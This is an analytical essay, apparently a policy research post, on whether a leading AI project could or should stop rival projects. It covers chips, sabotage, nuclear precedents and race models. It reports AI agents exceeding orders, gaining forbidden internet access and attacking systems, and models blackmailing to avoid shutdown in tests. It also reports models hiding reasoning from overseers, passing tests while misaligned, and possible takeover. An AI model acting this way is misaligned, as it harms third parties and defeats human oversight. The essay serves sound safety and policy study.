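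METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that the company had not meant to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the public versions misbehave. But the leader would probably use its newest and least familiar model for a prevention plan, and would have to remove the model's safeguards against hacking if the plan required hacking.

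OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. If an AI exceeded its orders during a prevention campaign, a delay that long could be enough to start a war.

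Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic blames poor security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those last two faults are particularly worrying in an AI that has to stop rivals, because its operators would be asking it to do limited harm for a good reason and then stop.

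Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

### How far training helps

Developers can train much of this behaviour away, at least in situations they have thought of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their model at first misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation cut this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much data, to about 1 per cent.

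A less direct method did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. The researchers trained the model on conversations, quite unlike the test, in which it advised people who faced ethical dilemmas themselves. The model also behaved better in a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and his colleagues warn that training on the test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

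AI can now find some of these remedies itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. A leader with plenty of compute could use such agents to shorten its checks. But each of the ten faults already had a public test, and a leader would also have to worry about faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

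Researchers who study Claude's inner workings are more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers who read the model's written reasoning may therefore miss more of its thinking.

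These findings are compatible. Training works well where developers can test the result, and it sometimes carries over to quite different situations, but developers cannot yet predict when it will. Stopping every rival would be a new situation for any AI. A 1 per cent rate of misbehaviour would be too high, because if the leader used 10,000 agents, about 100 might misbehave. A single agent set up the main message board that 1,200 agents eventually joined.

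### What a leader can conclude from its tests

Suppose the leading project thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned. An aligned AI always passes the project's tests, and a misaligned one passes half the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. If the project has trained the AI on the tests, so that a misaligned one passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a perfect score can be weak evidence that an AI is aligned.

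Whether 11 per cent is low enough depends on how dangerous the rivals are. In the earlier example of ten projects, stopping the other nine was worth a risk of catastrophe of up to about 60 per cent if the projects were very dangerous, but only 8.6 per cent if they were fairly careful. If a misaligned AI would turn the attempt into a catastrophe but do little harm in its ordinary work, a leader could go ahead at 11 per cent against very dangerous rivals but not against fairly careful ones. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept almost even odds of a billion deaths makes sense only if he is right that the alternative is far worse.

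In this example, the leader's tests would have to catch at least 63 per cent of misaligned AIs to get below 8.6 per cent. The leader has no good way to measure that, because it has no misaligned superintelligences to try the tests on. It can plant faults in weaker models and count how many its tests find, but a more capable AI may be better at recognising when it is being tested. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. No project has a lead that long over its nearest rival, so a leader would have to get most of that time by agreement with the projects it was thinking of stopping.

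## The means of stopping a rival and how they have worked

If rivals will not agree to wait, the leading project can try to hold them back. From mildest to most severe, it can outcompete or buy them, deny them chips, use threats to make them accept inspections, sabotage them secretly, or attack them openly. None of these methods requires a superintelligence, and companies and governments have already tried most of them on AI or nuclear projects.

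### Outcompeting and buying out

A leading company can deprive its rivals of the money and people they need to train their next models by taking their customers, hiring their researchers or buying the rivals outright. This is the mildest of the five ways to stop a rival and the only one that a company could normally use legally. The delay lasts until the rival's researchers find another backer.

A company that buys a rival gets its computers and contracts, but the staff can leave and take what they know with them, and they tend to find a new backer quickly. Google bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI laboratories, in January 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly so that Google would not control advanced AI alone. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Competition works even less well against a developer that gives its models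 away, as several Chinese companies do, or one that a government will fund at a loss.

A government can take over the AI companies in its own country. One reader of the *AI 2040* launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) argued that American law already allows this, and that a candidate who promised it would have an advantage over any opponent with a subtler AI policy. A takeover would end the domestic race, but foreign projects would continue.

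### Denying chips

Export controls reach those foreign projects by limiting their compute, which is feasible because the chip supply chain is narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips. A handful of factories make them, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that the most advanced chips also require machines from a single Dutch company. Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the controls hold back, credits American export controls with helping to defend the democracies' large lead in compute.

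The American government has closed at least part of the gap that let Chinese companies use American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

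The best available estimate of the effect comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026). According to its unnamed sources, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the overseas chips entirely. How far that would set Moonshot back depends on how much each release improves on the last. Suppose it now releases a model every six months, and each matches the best American model of seven months earlier. Moonshot is then 7 months behind on the day of a release and 13 months behind just before the next one, or 10 on average. If it released models yearly and each still matched the best American model of seven months earlier, the average would rise to 13 months. But if each release brought only the usual improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its old pace and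 fall another six months behind every year.

Smuggling weakens the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is significant because Nvidia has more to lose from stricter controls than almost anyone. Prevention depends on whether smuggling supplies a few researchers or a whole frontier project, and his admission doesn't establish which.

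The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so they may delay Chinese projects most in the first few years and least when the leader most wants a delay. They also do nothing about chips already in China.

### Inspection under threat

Inspection lets a rival keep its chips but requires it to show what it is doing with them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in each data centre and add a jointly checked facility that could analyse sensitive data without revealing it. A project with a lead of months would have to start building this long before it was sure of being ahead.

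A rival may accept inspectors because it wants the same assurance about others, or because refusing would bring something worse. Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example of the second reason. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). They dismantled what the bombs had missed, and Iraq never rebuilt the programme.

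The inspections in Iraq succeeded, but the United States did not believe they had. The inspectors left in 1998, American suspicions grew, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that no longer existed. Inspection can fail this way even when the inspected country has stopped building weapons, because it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden.

Iraq had also just lost a war, whereas a nuclear-armed rival would probably refuse one-sided inspections and demand to inspect the leader too. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the problems start with this demand.

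### Sabotage and Plan B

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a verified slowdown agreed with China and compares it with four other courses the United States might take. In one of these, Plan B, the American government is the leading project, and it sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra time on safety. *AI 2040* does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, and the sabotage is meant to create one.

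The branch begins with the president announcing an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow its rules will share in the benefits of advanced AI, and "Nations that don't will become our adversaries". The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American companies into a single project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but they get no good answer because Washington will not let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

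The conflict then escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. Each country acts because it fears the other will get there first, and neither is a villain in the story. By 2031, as Hamamoto recounts, the president's advisers are pressing for one of two bad choices, handing control to the AIs or escalating towards war. The sabotage has given the government more time, but the government has used it up without reaching a point where it can safely stop.

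Kokotajlo describes Plan B as an option a government could choose at once or keep as a fallback in case negotiations fail. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July, he says the scenario's negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. The fallback therefore becomes necessary partly because of an American decision. A government that expects to fall back on sabotage may also try less hard to make an acceptable offer.

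The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. They think a government that carried it out well might gain more time than it would by spending its existing lead on safety. But they consider the risk of war high, and they think even a well-executed Plan B would be much worse than the deal they recommend or a complete shutdown of frontier AI. They also fear that politicians would adopt the sabotage and drop the slowdown. The United States would then race as fast as ever, with power more concentrated and a conflict with China already under way.

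Lifland has given rough estimates for the American options, assuming each begins in early 2029, but he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

| Course | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
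| Domestic regulation plus measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| Plan B | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical force | 50% | 25% |

By Lifland's estimates, most of the improvement over racing comes without any sabotage. Moving from regulation and export controls to Plan B raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by only five percentage points and does not raise the chance of a great future. The extra time presumably helps with alignment, but the conflict and concentration of power do offsetting harm. For the recommended deal, he estimates a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover and a 42 per cent chance of a great future. If he is even roughly right, a government should exhaust the milder measures before it considers sabotage, and may then have little to gain from it.

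Covert sabotage can damage a rival's software, its equipment or the parts it has on order. AI is making software easier to sabotage. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided. However, the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. A rival government's best data centre would have defenders, probably with capable AI of their own.

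The saboteur also has to know what to hit and whether the attack worked. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than advocates of deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage acknowledge. A project that secretly recovers from an attack is more dangerous to the leader than one the leader never attacked, because the leader believes it has more time than it does.

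The leader is vulnerable to sabotage too, and an American government that began a campaign of it today would invite one in return. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American data centres depend on key components made in China, that China could compromise many of these for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

### Armed attack

Bombing a data centre destroys the building and the chips in it. The delay depends largely on how quickly the rival can replace them, so an attack would probably set China back further if export controls still limited its supply of chips. Judging by Lifland's figures, physical force would gain about a year more than cyberattacks alone. However, the victim knows it is under attack, and its government may feel that it has to respond.

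American policy analysts have begun to discuss the option openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026) covered the report under a much more alarming headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. An exercise might also persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake. Still, data centres are becoming likelier targets as they grow in importance, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also suggests.

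The nuclear age is the obvious source of evidence on what happens when a leader tries to stop others from building a decisive weapon. The United States has been in this position with the Soviet Union, China, Iraq and Iran.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States first tried to control the supply of uranium. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, helped set up a joint American and British trust to buy up the world's uranium. By the end of 1945 he estimated that the trust controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing it. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb.

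The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had controlled almost all the uranium on the market, but the Soviet Union got its uranium elsewhere. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which saved them about a year, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). They then mined ore in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia.

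Some Americans wanted to use the bomb itself to preserve the monopoly. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country outside a firm alliance have atomic weapons, and would destroy its ability to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking soon because he thought waiting would only make the war worse. Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such thinking was fairly common among American officers and officials and grew stronger as the American advantage shrank.

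It came to nothing partly because the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. When David Lilienthal, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of them was assembled and ready. The armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years, while a large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe.

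Even with a larger arsenal, the United States could not count on defeating the Soviet Union quickly. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, which could have killed millions of people. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

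American leaders also did not know how soon their nuclear monopoly would end. On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. By then the American stockpile was approaching 170 bombs, so the United States became able to mount a serious nuclear attack at about the time its monopoly ended.

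Many Americans also thought preventive war was wrong. Truman said publicly in 1950 that such wars were a weapon of dictators and not of free democracies. It is hard to tell how much this moral objection mattered, since there were also practical reasons not to attack. Someone who believes that AI will give the leader a far more complete advantage could say that American restraint has never really been tested.

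The other attempt was an offer that Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made in June 1946. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onwards, and could inspect any country. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great-power veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

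The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its programme while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more, whereas Gromyko's would have had the Americans give up their bombs with no way of checking what the Soviet Union was doing. While the commission debated, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because it needed Soviet agreement.

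A better offer might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, and his spies had given him much of the design. Still, the failure of the Baruch Plan counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader can win a lasting agreement by offering to share benefits while it is ahead. The United States was the only country with the bomb, yet the two sides could not agree on who would disarm first and who would inspect whom. Aschenbrenner could reply that Baruch made no threat and set no deadline, and that the Soviet Union, unlike China in Aschenbrenner's plan, could still expect to catch up.

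### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States considered force again when China approached its first nuclear test. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the Chinese programme, without success, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather accept a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack to prevent it, and China tested a bomb the next month.

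In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from Iraq's nuclear programme, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a proper weapons programme. For years many people had cited the raid as proof that prevention works. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but without a proper weapons programme. The new programme was secret and kept away from the inspectors who had been visiting the reactor. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later, despite much waste and confusion, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

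The raid may therefore have delayed Iraq's ability to make a weapon but made it more determined to have one. We can't know what would have happened without the raid, and Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway. The Gulf War and the inspectors later ended that programme, but Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

A similar Israeli raid in 2007 turned out better for Israel. It destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had one main site, depended heavily on foreign help and could avoid public humiliation because Israel kept quiet about the attack for years. A large country with its own engineers and many data centres looks more like Iraq or Iran than Syria.

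The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. By the usual estimate, it wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials later said it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year or two. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), because Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, which led researchers to discover it, and their discovery showed Iran what to look for.

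In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and it stopped cooperating with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The strikes destroyed much of the equipment, but afterward the agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States went to war with Iran again the following year. A reader of the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues cited that war as a sign of how little AI figured in American foreign policy.

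In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps analysed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. Governments were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Their *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined the effects of attacks from 1942 to 2007 and found that force sometimes delayed a programme but was not a reliable way to end one.

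The earlier finding makes the later one harder to interpret, because governments attack the programmes they fear most, and these may belong to the states least likely to give up. If such a state rebuilds after an attack, the attack may have prompted it to rebuild, or it may have been determined to continue anyway. China, an autocracy that fought American troops in Korea and disagrees with Washington about Taiwan, also fits the profile of a country the United States would be tempted to attack, but we can't infer from this whether an attack would succeed.

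### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear materials are heavy and radioactive and take years to produce, whereas a trained AI model is a file. An attacker can destroy the data centre that trained it, but a copy on a few disks elsewhere would survive, as would the researchers' knowledge. The lost uranium in Iran shows that even physical stocks can go missing, and a government could distribute thousands of copies of its best model without moving anything that satellites could detect.

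Copies are of limited use without compute, however, and advanced chips are harder to obtain than uranium. Groves's monopoly failed because countries all over the world have uranium in the ground. To make advanced chips, a country has to build factories and master some of the most difficult manufacturing there is, which China has spent many years and a great deal of money trying to do. A leader that controls the supply of chips may therefore be able to hold a rival back for longer than Groves held back the Soviet Union.

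But rivals may need fewer chips as methods improve. Suppose controls and sabotage leave a rival with a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous system would need today. The rival will have enough in just over four years if researchers cut the requirement threefold every year, or in two years if they cut it tenfold every year. Some of these improvements would come from the leader. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He told 80,000 Hours that slowing American research would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American research.

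He also points to a difference that makes the leader's position worse than Truman's. A government has little reason to fear that its own nuclear weapons will turn on it, so the United States could wait out its monopoly in reasonable safety, losing only its advantage over other countries. The owner of an advanced AI may be in danger from its own system even after it has stopped every rival.

Finally, attempts to stop a nuclear programme can succeed by gaining time. If an attack sets the programme back ten years, a new government may come to power and lose interest, as happened in South Africa in 1989 without any attack. A leading AI project that fears an unsafe superintelligence, however, has to keep stopping its rivals until somebody makes the technology safe. If each attack gains two years, a twenty-year halt takes ten attacks. Even if each attack had only a 5 per cent chance of starting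 a major war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 40 per cent.

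## How rivals respond to the plan

A company or government that plans to stop all other AI projects must first spend years hiring people, buying chips and building systems. During that time, its rivals may learn or guess the plan and respond before it can act.

### The effects of the intention alone

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) imagines a company that plans to use its AI to shut down every other AI project by force. Force here includes violence, but also hacking into a competitor's computers and flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get a competitor closed by legal means. Critch agrees that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an AI that kills everyone, but he objects to a company planning to deal with them by itself.

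Some of the harm falls on the company. It has to hire people who will accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the company grows, its employees know one another less well, and they may suspect a newcomer with ordinary opinions of being disloyal to the plan. If they build a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, and they may act rashly.

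Employees also change jobs, so competitors would hear of the plan and learn that the company is willing to destroy their hardware. They might fear being hurt, too, if a raid on a data centre went wrong. Critch expects frightened competitors to take more risks and care less about safety. If he is right, the plan would strengthen the case for stopping them by making them more reckless.

He does want humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to build them. A company could instead show influential outsiders what its early systems can do, and the outsiders could then help to regulate the technology. (In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests spreading the work across many people and institutions.)

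Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the emergency tools sounded obviously impossible in real life, and told Critch to try something vastly simpler first, such as getting a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Another commenter accepted that planning to act alone causes problems, but thought it was still far more likely to succeed than trying to get all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that his critics were judging the act apart from the long preparation it requires, which frightens everyone else. A year later, the same commenter conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI research, though they still had not banned it.

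One reader doubted that the intention to stop rivals would make much difference, because companies already have plenty of reasons to race. Another suggested a norm that nobody should found a company to stop the others, but that a well-meaning team that happens to gain the power to stop them should use it. Well-meaning teams would then have no reason to race one another, since each would be happy for any of them to act. But this norm works only if the teams trust one another's motives and engineering, and the founding of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google suggests that they may not.

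### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

Nobody has measured how much such fears change what AI developers do, but a simple model shows why the effect could be large. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

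A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions gains a little extra chance of winning, in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team settles on *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or on total safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive further formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

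| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity always make a disaster more likely. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. There are exceptions at larger values of *µ*, when skill counts for more than risk-taking. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

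An alliance of democracies that openly sets out to defeat everyone else could lose most of the safety it would gain by merging. In the table, if five teams with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two camps and their enmity doesn't change, the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to zero when nobody knows any team's capability. If the merger makes the two camps complete enemies, the chance falls only to 50 per cent. When everyone knows every team's capability, a merger that makes the camps complete enemies leaves the chance at about 67 per cent.

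In the model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next team, Δ. The next team can win only by taking at least Δ less precaution than the leader. If the leader's safety is *s*, narrowly winning gives the rival an expected payoff of *s* − Δ, and letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most precaution the leader can take without giving the rival a reason to cut its own precautions and win.

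If the leader is 0.3 ahead and its rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader's AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the rival then discovers that the leader means to shut it down, and its enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 70 per cent. The leader would have to double its lead to get back to 40 per cent.

These figures are only illustrative. The model leaves out the main benefit of prevention, which is stopping a reckless project from later destroying what a careful winner has built, because the race in the model ends with the first AI. The teams in the model also cannot bargain with or attack one another.

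Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies the result about information by finding that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge of the gap reduces the risk unless winning is highly decisive. A leader that intends to stop everyone else makes winning more decisive. The leading American companies are also close together, which is when such knowledge is most dangerous.

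### Why companies race even when they expect to lose by it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good.

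Dziuda explains this apparent paradox in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −10, and any winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, then winning is worth 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, while watching another company win is worth −2. A company would therefore stop the race if it could, but will stay in if all it can do is drop out.

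In this model, a leading company would make the race safer by buying some of its rivals, but depriving the remaining ones of chips might not make it safer. When there are few companies, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, because they can then put more into safety as well as speed. This does not settle what happens if a leader restricts only one rival's resources, but it is a reason not to assume that having fewer resources makes a rival safer.

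The three researchers also find that if a company can convincingly commit itself to caution, its competitors can be expected to slow down. A company that plans to stop its competitors commits itself to nearly the opposite, because it has to build advanced AI before they do.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

States, like companies, may race because they expect others to. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a self-interested state would do better to pause. In their model of a frontrunner and a laggard, a state runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses. The choice depends on the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how uncertain the states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

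Four situations can result. Both states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little. They are most likely to both race when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Finally, a frontrunner confident of winning may pause while the laggard takes the chance to race. This last case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", is why a responsible leader would want the power to stop its rival.

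A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows how the leader's plans affect it. Suppose the leader is holding back. If the laggard races, it is sure to finish first, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it also holds back, it is sure to lose safely. Let victory be worth 1, catastrophe −*C*, and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the laggard races unless a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If *W* is 0.7, it holds back once a catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad. A leader that intends to use its victory to control everyone else raises *W* towards 1, which makes it harder to persuade the laggard to wait.

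Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite experts' open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. This evidence reflects the views of scientists and voters more than those of the people who would order a race. President Trump, for example, insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In this model, states also become more likely to race as they grow more certain that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress may therefore make states both more afraid of the technology and more eager to build it.

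*The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, acknowledges that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. It claims only that a pause need not be against a state's interests.

### The trap in a national race

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence would create an extreme one. The case for racing depends on two assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. But if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.

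Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But satellites can see data centres, and spies can watch supply chains, electricity use and researchers.
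- China might think that it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

China can keep up with the American project if it can steal the project's work, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever it expected. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* should hold back if 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore be enough even if they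 were far from perfect.

A plan to stop rivals changes that result. Suppose the rival expects the leader to subjugate it if the leader races alone, and values that outcome at −20 instead of zero, with the other payoffs unchanged. The rival would need to be more than 72 per cent sure that the leader will hold back before it does the same. Much of Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections therefore depends on how bad it would be to come second.

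Rendall and colleagues reach a similar position without assuming that states are so rational or well informed. They name three dangers in a race for superintelligence: a rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. War could start because AI is so hard to measure that both sides believe they would win, or because automated weapons leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. People could lose control because a race takes time and staff away from safety research and makes the two countries less willing to share what they learn.

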